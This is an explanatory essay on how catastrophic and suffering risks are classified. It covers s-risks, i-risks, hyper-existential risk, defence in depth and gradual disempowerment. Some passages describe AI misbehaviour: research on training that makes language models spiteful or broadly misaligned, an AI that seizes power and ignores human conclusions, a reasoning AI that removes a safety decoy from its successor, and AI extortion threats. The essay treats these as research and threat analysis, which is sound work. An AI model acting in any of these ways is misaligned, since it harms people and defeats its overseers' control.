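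The boundary between the first two types is not entirely clear. 80,000 Hours lists indifference to other groups as a cause of agential s-risks, whereas Baumann treats it as typical of incidental ones. Threats are also hard to classify. Matt intended Greta to suffer, but only as a way to make her obey. Daniel avoided the problem by treating conflict as a separate route to s-risks, alongside accident and evil intent.

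S-risks with different causes need different remedies. A cheap way to design artificial workers that feel no pain might prevent an incidental s-risk, but it would not stop a sadistic dictator. A remedy for one type might even make another worse. DiGiovanni notes that if humans' descendants settled space, they could relieve natural suffering there but would also have the resources to cause much more.

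### Why the worst risk need not come first

Daniel warned his audience against arguing that preventing s-risks is the best thing to do because s-risks are the worst risks, though he did not accuse anyone of having made this argument. It assumes that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks. He thought this premise was false on nearly any set of values if "worst" refers only to scope and severity. It also matters how likely a risk is, how much people can do about it (its tractability), and how much others are already doing (its neglectedness).

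Suppose one disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as another. If a million dollars would lower the probability of the worse disaster by one in ten million, or that of the lesser one by one in a thousand, the money would do ten times as much good if spent on the lesser disaster. If nothing could be done about the worse disaster, spending money on it would be pointless, however terrible it was.

Daniel argued that s-risks were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, since both depend on technologies that many people already expected for other reasons, most importantly artificial minds that can suffer and superintelligent AI. Like many people, he had at first thought s-risks too far-fetched to worry about. He came to distrust that reaction because people judge probabilities partly by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an event that has never happened.

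Baumann gave three further replies in *S-risks: An introduction* (2017). First, an s-risk could occur in many unrelated ways, so the chance of at least one may be considerable even if each is improbable. Second, the underlying assumptions, that technology will keep advancing and that powerful people may not care enough about the powerless, are plausible. Third, factory farming is a smaller-scale precedent that came from economic incentives, not malice.

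The reply that many routes lead to s-risks is persuasive only if the routes are largely independent. Twenty independent routes with a probability of 0.5% each would have a combined probability of about 9.5%. But many of the scenarios require both space settlement and artificial minds that can suffer. If the chance of getting both were 2%, the scenarios that need both could not have a combined probability above 2%, however many there were. DiGiovanni acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer.

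Critics sometimes compare the case for reducing s-risks to Pascal's wager, the argument that hell is so bad that people should obey religious commands however unlikely it is that God exists. Daniel rejected the comparison because Pascal's argument relied on one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books and gave no reason to think one kind of hell more likely than another. Concern about s-risks, by contrast, rests on scientific theories and general knowledge of how the world works. This is a good answer if the probability of an s-risk is something like 1%. It would be less convincing if the probability were one in a trillion, since the case would then depend almost entirely on the size of the stakes, as in the larger of Bostrom's calculations.

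Estimates differ widely. 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself, which is partly why it focuses more on extinction. DiGiovanni likewise says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely. Neither directly contradicts Daniel, because his definition includes futures that contain vast suffering but are still better than extinction. One reason for optimism is that most agents try to be happy and avoid suffering, so few would have a motive to create a terrible world. Daniel answered that wars and factory farms don't require anyone to value suffering for its own sake.

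### What anyone could do about them

Althaus and Gloor thought s-risks might be easier to reduce than utopia is to achieve. In their view, a future with vast happiness and very little suffering requires many things to go right, while steering away from the worst outcomes might require much less control. In DiGiovanni's example, making a powerful AI reliably do what its users intend may be extremely difficult, but preventing it from causing s-risks might require solving only parts of that problem, such as stopping it from carrying out cruel threats.

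Some work would reduce the risk of extinction but not s-risks, or the reverse. Daniel gave the toy example of a superintelligent AI that shuts down by default after 1,000 years. The shutdown would do little to prevent extinction, because the AI could kill everyone long before then, but it would prevent suffering that might otherwise last for billions of years. Shelters can help people survive a disaster, but Daniel thought that, to a first approximation, they would do nothing to improve the future that survivors went on to create. Althaus and Gloor suspected that shelters might make that future worse, because a rebuilt civilisation could have worse values and more dangerous arms races.

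Nobody can predict the effects of an action over millions of years, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. DiGiovanni replies that people may not need to look so far ahead. If the world could soon settle into one of two conditions, each likely to last a very long time, and one is much more prone to s-risks, it is enough to predict how present actions will affect which one comes about. An alternative is to leave the problem to later generations, who will know more, and put them in a better position to solve it. He admits that it may still be very hard to tell which conditions are more dangerous. His reply also works only if some kind of lock-in is close enough for people today to influence.

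Some efforts to prevent suffering could also backfire. DiGiovanni points out that persuading people to care about more kinds of minds might prevent cruelty, but people who value those minds might create many more of them, some of which could have miserable lives. Teaching an AI to care about them would also make a near miss more damaging. Alignment, or making AI reliably follow its designers' wishes, could help a malevolent person who controlled the AI. DiGiovanni therefore doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks, although it might prevent some of them.

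A simpler argument for working on s-risks is that few people do. In 2016 Althaus and Gloor knew of only one organisation that focused mainly on s-risks, their own, and 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on them. When few people work on a problem, the most effective opportunities are more likely to still be available. This advantage shrinks if other people are already doing the same things for different reasons. For example, reducing political polarisation might help to prevent s-risks, but many people work on that because they want better government.

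### The exchange rate between happiness and suffering

Whether preventing s-risks should take priority over preventing extinction depends partly on values. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special or overriding weight to preventing suffering. On some of these views, happiness can outweigh suffering, but only if there is much more of it. On others, including some forms of negative utilitarianism, preventing the worst suffering always comes first. DiGiovanni also discusses a related principle, the Asymmetry, according to which creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Someone could accept the Asymmetry and still think that making existing people happier matters as much as relieving their pain.

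Althaus and Gloor compare efforts to prevent extinction to buying lottery tickets. A few tickets win a future that almost everyone would call a utopia. Others win futures with great happiness and some serious suffering, and the worst win suffering on an unprecedented scale. Buying more tickets is good only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than the buyer's exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. If the ratio is 100 to 1, someone with an exchange rate of 10 should buy, while someone with a rate of 1,000 should not.

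Some well-known effective altruists had told Althaus and Gloor that they put the expected ratio of happiness to suffering at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor agreed that the ratio was probably greater than one, and plausibly quite a bit greater, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But they thought a ratio of a million to one would require an enormous amount of evidence, given how many mistakes and surprises are possible. They suspected that wishful thinking had influenced the estimate.

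The expected ratio of happiness to suffering can be high even if most futures contain more suffering than happiness. Althaus and Gloor noted that a few unlikely futures may account for most of the expected happiness. For example, if nine out of ten futures contain one unit of happiness and two of suffering, and the tenth contains 1,000 units of happiness and ten of suffering, the expected ratio is about 36 to 1.

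Someone can expect the future to be good overall and still put s-risks first. Suppose that, if humanity survives, the future will contain an expected 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. One project would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and another would reduce the expected suffering by 5%, or half a unit. If happiness and suffering count equally, the first project is worth 0.9 and the second about 0.5. If suffering counts double, the first is worth 0.8 and the second about 1, so the second is better even though the future is still worth +80 overall. The result also depends on how much each project can achieve, so disagreements about tractability may matter as much as disagreements about ethics.

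Critics can object that the arguments for s-risks work just as well in reverse, since an indifferent AI that might create suffering minds by accident might also create happy ones. Althaus and Gloor grant this, but reply that anyone who gives suffering even a little extra weight will probably expect such accidents to do more harm than good. They also argue that value is more fragile than disvalue, so a random arrangement of matter is more likely to produce something terrible than something wonderful. People want their lives to contain particular things, such as relationships and achievements, whereas intense pain is bad in almost any context.

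That reply depends on what one counts as good. If a few seconds of isolated bliss are as good as a few seconds of isolated agony are bad, as some utilitarians would say, then value is no more complicated than disvalue, and accidents should produce both about equally often. The reply is much stronger for people who think a good life needs more than pleasure.

Uncertainty about ethics might also be a reason to take s-risks seriously. Nearly everyone agrees that extreme suffering is bad, but people disagree about what makes a future good, so reducing s-risks should appeal to people with many different views. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued instead, much as Ord did in reply to pessimists, that uncertainty favours preventing extinction, because survivors would have time to reflect. DiGiovanni replies that reflection might not help if humans lose control of the future. Distant settlements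 in space might be unable to coordinate, and an AI that had taken power would have no reason to follow the conclusions people reached. In either case, humanity would have survived but could do very little to prevent an s-risk.

### Knutsson on imposing risks for a pure benefit

The arguments so far mostly compare expected amounts of happiness and suffering. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction* (2025), the philosopher Simon Knutsson instead asks when it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk. He draws on a branch of philosophy that holds that imposing risks on others always needs a justification. A risk is harder to justify if the possible harm is severe, if the person exposed has not consented, or if someone else will receive the benefit.

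Knutsson adds that it is especially hard to justify if the benefit is "pure", meaning that it does not reduce anything bad. Suppose a driver taking a badly injured person to hospital goes faster than usual to save them from chronic pain. This slightly increases the danger to pedestrians, but most people would accept it. Driving the same way merely to make someone else's pleasure more intense would be much harder to defend.

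Knutsson then applies this to the idea of settling space to create vast numbers of happy lives. This could also lead to extreme suffering, perhaps with more intense pain than any being can feel today. The victims could not have consented. They would also have had no chance of benefiting, because the good and bad futures would differ so much that different individuals would exist in each. They would therefore have suffered for the chance that other people would be happy. Knutsson thinks that nothing bad would have happened if nobody had created those happy people, and that a lifeless planet is not a disaster.

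He still regards the deaths and suffering in a catastrophe that kills everyone as a very large number of personal disasters, and says that they should matter as they would in any other mass death. But he denies that extinction is a separate moral concern. He concludes that efforts to prevent extinction or create a flourishing future should be limited to those that also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least do not increase it. Preventing great wars would qualify. He also suggests helping the victims of wars of aggression to defend themselves, which would relieve suffering now and might discourage later wars.

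Knutsson's argument seriously challenges anyone who relies mainly on Bostrom's 10⁵² possible lives, because it does not depend on how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering. He denies that the happiness in those lives, even if it far outweighed the suffering, could alone justify exposing other individuals to the risk. He also says the analysis does not rest on his more controversial doubt that positive value exists at all.

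The argument is harder to apply to ordinary life. Curing a child of a fatal disease allows the child to have descendants, some of whom may suffer terribly. Knutsson recognises that saving a life can enable later harm, but he does not say how much risk is too much. If any increase in the chance of astronomical suffering were enough to rule out an action, even medicine might be suspect. If small increases are acceptable for the sake of people alive today, many efforts to prevent extinction could be acceptable too, since they would save those people. His objection is then stronger against projects meant mainly to create more happy lives than against projects that prevent billions of deaths and, as a side effect, allow future generations to exist.

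People who work on s-risks do not face this objection, because preventing suffering is not a pure benefit and does not usually involve creating anyone. Knutsson expects their critics to object instead that they neglect something more important, such as people who are suffering now. He thinks a strong focus on s-risks can be defended against this, though he also wants significant resources to go to present suffering.

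### How two organisations treat s-risks now

80,000 Hours rated s-risks "sometimes recommended" in its 2022 profile. It said that working on them could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knew of fewer good opportunities than for its top priorities. In November 2026 its website listed s-risks among its "emerging priorities", along with the moral status of digital minds and the governance of space, rather than among its "core problems", which included engineered pandemics, war between great powers, and factory farming. The short 2022 profile was still its only one on s-risks.

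By 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk had narrowed its work to worst-case risks from advanced AI, which its *About us* page described as its mission. The page still gave reducing involuntary suffering as the center's main ethical focus, and said that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. It also stressed cooperation with people who hold other values, as Althaus and Gloor had done ten years earlier when they urged people worried about s-risks to compromise with those who want humanity to have a cosmic future.

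The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* describes two lines of research, both mainly about agential s-risks. One is about how language models acquire malicious traits such as spite and sadism. In 2025 the center's researchers tested whether training an AI on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss would make it spiteful in other situations. They also contributed to work on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave maliciously in many other situations.

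The other line of research is about preventing destructive conflicts between AI systems. It focuses on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. One proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, so that it treats a harmless event as if it were as bad as what its owners fear. Anyone trying to extort the AI could then threaten the harmless event instead, and nobody would suffer if they carried out the threat.

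In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 to fund its plans for 2026. These included research on when its own proposals would be safe to implement, because many intuitive ways of reducing s-risks could unintentionally make things worse.

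## I-risks and other newly named classes

The AI researcher Soenke Ziesche argued in the Ikigai Podcast's *The Impact of AI on Ikigai With Dr. Soenke Ziesche* that it isn't enough for people to survive and avoid suffering if they have no purpose in life. In *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI* (2020), he and Yampolskiy used the term *i-risk* for the risk that people, and potentially other minds, can no longer pursue their *ikigai*, a Japanese term for a reason or purpose to live.

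### How people might lose their purpose

A later paper by Ziesche and Yampolskiy, *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, separates two senses of *ikigai*. *Ikigai kan* is the feeling that life is worth living, and *ikigai taishō* is whatever produces that feeling. For a retired teacher who tutors the neighbours' children, the tutoring is the taishō and the satisfaction is the kan. AI threatens the taishō first, and Ziesche and Yampolskiy expected it to make many writers, designers and composers redundant. These people could carry on for pleasure, but it would be frustrating if a machine produced much better work in much less time.

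Ziesche came to this worry through research on how people spend their days. On the Ikigai Podcast, he divided time into personal upkeep, work or study, home and family duties, and free time. New technology will probably reduce the time people spend on work, study, and duties at home and give them more free time, and many people's ikigai may disappear with the work. But the same change would help people who have an ikigai but no time for it, a group that Ziesche and Yampolskiy mention in a footnote. They do not estimate whether the losses would outnumber the gains.

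The size of the danger also depends on what counts as ikigai. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from June 2024, Yampolskiy described it as something that a person is good at, that earns money and that society needs. By that definition, the complete technological unemployment he feared would take away everyone's ikigai. In their paper, he and Ziesche use a much broader idea and complain that Western writers often misinterpret the concept. Their examples include walking in the countryside and caring for a pet, which people could still do if machines did all the paid work.

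### Virtual worlds as a remedy

Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose using AI to replace the activities it takes away. An AI system would create a virtual world for each person, watch how they behaved in it, and keep adjusting it until it suited them. The paper gives examples for five types of ikigai, which it takes from Nicholas Kemp, the host of the Ikigai Podcast:

| Type | Meaning | Virtual version |
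|---|---|---|
| Yarigai | Things worth doing | Exploring another planet, or looking after an invented animal |
| Asobigai | The value of playing, including social life | Gossiping and joking with virtual characters |
| Hatarakigai | Work worth doing | Treating simulated patients |
| Manabigai | The value of learning | Learning a language that an AI has invented |
| Oshiegai | The value of teaching | Teaching virtual students |

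The weakest part of the proposal is that the virtual characters would also give each person exactly as much praise as they needed. To measure ikigai, Ziesche and Yampolskiy use a questionnaire of nine statements, including "I believe that I have some impact on someone." If the characters have no feelings, a person who spends all day with them and agrees with that statement is mistaken. If they have feelings, the belief may be true, but someone has created a population of minds to make people feel needed. Ziesche and Yampolskiy recognise that it would be wrong to harm such minds. If the minds suffered, this remedy for i-risks could create an s-risk.

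They deny that their proposal amounts to wireheading, or stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly, because people would still have to do something to get the feeling. They also expect people to get used to the idea after first finding it dystopian, as happened with other technologies. But they go too far in saying that efforts to tackle i-risks "cannot be dystopian". A drug that convinced everyone their lives had a purpose would be one such effort, and many people would find it horrifying.

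Yampolskiy also favored virtual worlds because people disagree about what they want AI to do. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he cited two religions that claim the same holy site. In separate virtual universes, each religion could have its own. An AI would then have to satisfy only one person in each universe, instead of finding a compromise among 8 billion. Someone would still have to make the underlying machines safe.

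### Is an i-risk anything new?

A new label is useful if it picks out outcomes that existing classes miss, or if it leads people to different remedies. Yampolskiy said that in an x-risk everyone is dead, in an s-risk everyone wishes they were dead, and in an i-risk people have lost their meaning. I-risks seem to fill a large gap here only because he uses "existential risk" to mean extinction. Bostrom's flawed realisation already includes a mature civilisation whose members are happy but lack something else crucial to a good future, which could be purpose.

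The loss would count as a flawed realisation only if it were irreparable, and neither paper defines i-risks that way. On the podcast, Yampolskiy worried mainly that society would change completely within a generation, too fast for people to work out a new way of living. That transition could be miserable, but children who never expected a career might not miss one, just as Ziesche and Yampolskiy expect people to get used to virtual worlds. The more adaptable people are, the less likely they are to lose their purpose for good. A lasting loss is easier to imagine if a powerful AI actively prevented people from pursuing their ikigai, a possibility Ziesche and Yampolskiy mention but do not explore.

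The loss would also have to be drastic. Suppose a good life is worth 10 units with a purpose and 7 without one. A world of comfortable but aimless people would keep 70% of its value, which would be disappointing but hardly "dismally" flawed. If achievement makes up nearly all the value of a life, the same world might keep only 5%. If only pleasure and pain matter, as hedonists think, nothing would be lost as long as people felt just as good. Whether i-risks are existential risks therefore depends on a theory of well-being, and Ziesche and Yampolskiy mostly avoid choosing one. They defend ikigai largely by citing studies that link it to better health and well-being.

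It is also unclear how an i-risk differs from mass unemployment. IAI's *The Japanese philosophy that could save us from AI* suggests that losing one's ikigai could be worse than losing a job because it would "cut more close to the heart". Although that may be true of one person, the two are still hard to tell apart across a society. Ziesche and Yampolskiy suggest watching rates of suicide and drug addiction and the number of *hikikomori*, people who withdraw from social life. These problems already exist and have many causes, so a rise could simply mean that more people were poor or lonely.

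Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, raised the good objection that people still play chess against each other and hold tournaments, even though computers are far better at it. Being outperformed does not make an activity pointless if the point is to compete with other people. The objection works less well for activities that aim at a result. A medical researcher wants patients to recover, and if an AI has already found the cure, the researcher has nothing left to contribute. This suggests that losing a job differs in kind from losing the chance to be useful at all, even as a volunteer.

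The i-risk label is of mixed use in finding remedies. It does suggest some separate work, since virtual worlds and the "ikigai designers" whom Ziesche imagines as a future profession would do nothing to prevent extinction. But Yampolskiy's answer to superintelligence was not to build it, which would deal with all three of his categories at once. The problem can also be studied without the label. In their work on meaning in life, the philosophers Nyholm and Rüther discuss a world in which machines have taken over most burdensome tasks.

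### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom makes the best case against treating the loss of purpose as inevitable. He supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, use it well, and then live in a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody's effort is needed for any practical purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that most earlier utopias were "shallow", meaning that they still had problems such as illness and scarcity but handled them better. Bostrom asks what people would do if there were no problems left.

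Bostrom's thought experiment goes beyond unemployment. People who lose their jobs can still exercise or study, but in Bostrom's solved world tiny robots could keep their bodies fit while they slept, and an AI could edit new knowledge directly into their brains. He calls the loss of work "shallow redundancy" and this wider loss "deep redundancy". Fridman's chess players would be safe from shallow redundancy, but they might not be safe from deep redundancy if anyone could become a grandmaster overnight.

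Bostrom nevertheless offers five "rings of defence" against futility, several of which The Independent describes. People with enhanced minds might appreciate new kinds of beauty. They could adopt artificial purposes, as people do when they climb Everest without needing to. They could also look after someone they love, or make someone a gift by hand to express their feelings. Bostrom calls this last defence "sociocultural entanglement", and it seems the strongest. A grandson may want the scarf his grandmother knitted even if a machine could make a better one.

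If this is right, Ziesche and Yampolskiy may be proposing the wrong remedy. Their virtual characters would give people an imitation of being needed by a particular person, which is the kind of purpose machines are least able to take away. People with more free time could get that purpose from one another.

Bostrom does not prove that purpose would survive. Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes a reviewer who complained that he surveys every possible answer instead of making specific predictions. But his main aim was not to predict. He compares deep utopia to a "philosophical particle accelerator", whose extreme conditions reveal what human values are made of, in a passage that appears in Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia*. The book gives reasons to think that a purposeful life is possible without need. If it is, people who drifted into aimlessness could later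 change their minds. In Ord's terms, they would be wasting their potential but would not have destroyed it.

### Hyper-existential catastrophes

Few single-letter labels besides x-risk, s-risk and i-risk seem to have both a named author and a definition. Other new classes have longer names, such as "hyper-existential catastrophe", which the Center on Long-Term Risk essay by Althaus and Gloor credits to Bostrom. In his Oxford talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) used the term for "some hell scenario" and gave it as a case in which maxipok would be wrong, because it might be worth accepting a slightly higher existential risk to make hell less likely.

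For example, suppose that an OK outcome is worth 1, extinction 0 and hell −100:

| Policy | OK outcome | Extinction | Hell | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89% | 10% | 1% | −0.11 |
| B | 88% | 11.5% | 0.5% | 0.38 |

Maxipok favours policy A because an OK outcome is more likely. Policy B is much better, because it halves the chance of hell.

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the idea into advice about design. He defined a hyperexistential risk as an AI whose outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. If programmers gave an AI an exact formula for everything people value, an error that reversed the formula's sign would cause a near miss of the kind DiGiovanni described. An extortionist could also learn from the formula which threats would be most effective.

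Programmers could try to solve this by adding a decoy, telling the AI that the worst possible thing is a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code written on it. An AI with its sign reversed would then fill the universe with harmless paper. Yudkowsky thought this would fail, because an intelligent AI would notice that the only reason anyone might produce the paper was that its own values singled it out. It would therefore leave the decoy out of any successor it built. He preferred that early AI systems never contain a complete description of human values, and especially not of what people consider worse than death. People who label examples to train the AI could give death and everything worse than death the same label.

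This advice differs from the usual approach to existential risk. Yudkowsky thought any AI powerful enough to save the world was only a few errors away from one that could destroy it, so designers could do little more than try to prevent the errors. He thought hells were a much smaller target, and designers could keep well away from them. Teaching an AI everything about human values might make extinction less likely, but it would also bring the AI closer to the information needed to create a hell.

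Yudkowsky admitted that he was partly hoping the target was small. Leaving out what people dread would also not prevent incidental s-risks, since an AI that is indifferent to suffering can cause it without that information. The advice is hard to apply to language models, because the huge amounts of human writing they learn from include detailed accounts of what people fear most.

Definitions of the class vary. The EA Forum equates it with "hellish" existential catastrophes, which it defines as those that destroy humanity's potential and also create negative value on an astronomical scale. An AI that kept a thousand people in misery for ten years before killing everyone would meet Yudkowsky's definition but not this one. Under either definition, the class differs from s-risks, because some s-risks leave the future good overall.

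Even so, hyper-existential catastrophe passes both tests better than i-risk does. Bostrom's four classes do not separate hells from futures that are merely worthless, and the distinction can change which policy is best and how designers should build an AI.

### Downside risks

Gloor later proposed *downside risks*, a category wider than s-risks. These are risks of events that would bring about disvalue on a cosmically significant scale, whether suffering or something else, such as inequality or frustrated preferences. For example, a galaxy permanently divided into castes, in which even the lowest caste lived comfortably, would not be an s-risk because it would contain no severe suffering, but an egalitarian might consider it a disaster.

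Gloor used the idea to explain why some people should focus on preventing bad futures instead of creating excellent ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life on Earth continues much as it is, with one unit of suffering, and a 10% chance of a galaxy with a million units. Turning the first future into a paradise would prevent an expected 0.1 units, while lowering the chance of the second from 10% to 9% would prevent about 10,000.

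A critic replied that people who want to prevent bad outcomes may have little else in common. Someone who thinks only suffering matters might welcome the end of the world, while someone who gives suffering slightly more weight than happiness might want humanity to settle space. Gloor answered that, in practice, most moral views recommend one of two broad sets of priorities for the long-term future, depending on whether each view makes it easier to create good or to prevent harm.

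That is a reasonable way to sort moral views, but it is less useful for sorting risks. Two people could agree that downside risks should come first but disagree about whether the comfortable caste society was one. Even if they agreed, preventing castes would probably mean stopping a small group from taking permanent power, which might do nothing for artificial workers in pain. Anthis, in *Brief Thoughts on the Prioritization of Quality Risks*, contrasts another broad category with extinction risk but ties it to a particular project, persuading people to care about more kinds of beings. The term "downside risk" isn't tied to any such project until someone specifies the harm.

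## Classifying catastrophes by how they happen

Most of the classes so far describe how a catastrophe ends, which is little help in preventing one. An asteroid, a nuclear war and an engineered virus could all end in human extinction, but a telescope that detects asteroids doesn't help stop a virus. Baumann's typology was an exception, since he sorted s-risks by what would cause the suffering. Other researchers have sorted existential risks by the process that leads to them, so that each class helps identify a place to intervene.

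### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Bostrom's grid puts every existential risk in a single box, marked X, and so does not distinguish between them. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which first appeared in 2018, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) accept his account of the outcomes to avoid. But they argue that researchers had concentrated on spectacular events that lead directly to those outcomes and had neglected slower routes.

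They take three terms from the study of disasters. A *hazard* is an external source of danger, a *vulnerability* is a weakness that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and *exposure* is the way the two come into contact. If the hazard is an earthquake, the vulnerability is buildings that cannot withstand it, and the exposure is their location in an earthquake zone. Liu and colleagues combine the three in a formula:

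Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The formula is given without units, so nobody could use it to calculate a probability. But it shows that people can reduce a risk without changing the hazard, as a city does when it strengthens its buildings. The exceptions are hazards so extreme that no preparation would help, such as a physics experiment that made this part of the universe uninhabitable.

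The formula also allows for catastrophes without a spectacular hazard. If a society is fragile enough, a minor shock may cause it to collapse. The "boring apocalypses" of the title are catastrophes of this kind.

Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food and air, and no law can remove them. Others come from omission, like the lack of a system to deflect asteroids, or from negligence, like the world's dependence on a few staple crops that could all fall to disease. A few are intentional. For example, some governments keep nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, accepting a greater danger of accidental war because they want a stronger deterrent. They could change how they control these missiles.

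If terrorists release an engineered virus, the virus is the hazard, and the obvious remedies are to stop anyone from making it and to produce vaccines quickly. The vulnerabilities include public distrust of the authorities and the lack of an effective international body to manage the crisis, which better institutions could reduce. One exposure that Liu and colleagues list is the biological weapons that states keep as a deterrent, and governments could end it by destroying their stocks. The researchers worry that politicians will choose a simple technical fix, such as more vaccine factories, and believe they have solved the whole problem.

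The three categories are hard to keep apart. Liu and colleagues treat synthetic biology as both a source of hazards and a form of exposure. They class international travel as a vulnerability, although it is also how a virus would reach people. The overlap hardly matters to someone looking for possible remedies, but two researchers could easily classify the same disaster differently. *What could go wrong?* notes that a 2023 report for the United Nations disaster-risk office nonetheless applied this vocabulary to hazards that could escalate into global or existential catastrophes.

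### How a disaster starts, spreads and kills everyone

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, instead follow a disaster through time. To cause extinction, it must get past three layers of defence. Prevention stops it from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. Each disaster gets one label for each layer:

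- *Origin* is how it starts. It may be natural or the work of people. If only a few people cause it, it is "unseen" when they did not foresee the harm, an "accident" when they foresaw but did not intend it, and "malicious" when they meant it. If very many people cause it, it may be "latent", like the damage from asbestos before anyone knew about it, a "commons" problem that people know about but fail to cooperate on, or a "conflict".
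- *Scaling* is how it becomes global. An asteroid strike is "large" from the beginning. Nuclear war has "leverage", because a few people can start it. An epidemic is "cascading", because it grows through many small steps.
- *Endgame* is how it finishes humanity off. It might be everywhere at once, like a poison throughout the atmosphere ("ubiquity"), travel with people ("vector"), or involve someone who hunts down the survivors ("agency"). It might also kill indirectly, by ruining the environment ("habitat") or by removing some ability that people need for long-term survival ("capability").

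Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use an engineered pandemic as one of their examples. Each label suggests a different remedy:

| Stage | Class | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Malicious | Combat extremism and restrict access to dangerous information |
| Scaling | Cascading | Detect the outbreak early, keep plans ready and slow the spread |
| Endgame | Vector | Maintain shelters and isolated, self-sufficient communities |

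If the same virus escaped from a laboratory, only the first label would change, to "accident". Better safety procedures would then help more than efforts to counter extremism, but the other remedies would stay the same.

The labels also separate disasters that usually share a name, such as nuclear war. In one scenario, a faulty warning system leads a country to launch its missiles, and the smoke cools the Earth until nobody can grow food. In another, a conventional war escalates into a nuclear one, civilisation collapses and never recovers, and a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided kills the survivors. Both end in human extinction, but a more reliable warning system might prevent the first war and would do little about the second, which calls for diplomacy beforehand and help with rebuilding afterwards.

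The scheme comes with some simple mathematics. Let *c* be the probability that a danger causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. The probability of extinction is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

If *c* is 10%, *g* is 20% and *e* is 1%, then *p* is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. Lowering *c* by one percentage point, to 9%, reduces *p* by a tenth. Lowering *e* by half a point, to 0.5%, halves *p*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which of the three probabilities people can afford to halve the most times. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 100% and nearly impossible to change, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. For most other dangers, the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out, so a large enough budget should be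 split among all three.

They acknowledge that this leaves out interactions between the layers. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the spread of the disease but also delay research on a treatment. One disaster can also weaken the defences against another. The deadliest accident in aviation history happened on Tenerife, when two planes collided on a runway there. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many flights to Tenerife that planes could not use separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

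### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and takes the resources people need. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh contrasts accumulative risk with Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event".

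Her main scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have made rational public discussion almost impossible, and governments monitor their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too distrusted and divided to coordinate a response, and they drift into wars.

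The end is still sudden in this scenario, but the risk is accumulative because the earlier damage left society unable to survive a blackout that it might otherwise have survived. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the cyberattack is the hazard, and the previous fifteen years created the vulnerability.

Kasirzadeh thinks the two types of risk need different kinds of government action. For decisive risks, she recommends central controls on advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each monitor one part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system.

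Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing extinction or any permanent loss to humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection could make a collapse worldwide without making it permanent. Ord expected survivors to rebuild even after a worldwide collapse, and Kasirzadeh's scenario gives no clear reason why they could not. The scenario therefore illustrates a global catastrophic risk better than an existential one. She allows for this weaker interpretation when she discusses policy.

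Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting problems. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because real societies are complex, and she calls for monitoring that would give a warning before the damage reached a critical threshold. But she leaves finding the thresholds to later research, and without them nobody would know when to give the warning.

### Gradual disempowerment

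Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that needs neither a trigger nor an AI that seeks power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Governments need people to pay taxes, and even dictators need soldiers, who might refuse to obey.

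If AI systems did the work, generated the tax revenue and staffed the security forces, governments and companies would have much less reason to care what people wanted. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The change could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that kept people in charge might lose business to one that did not, and countries would face the same pressure.

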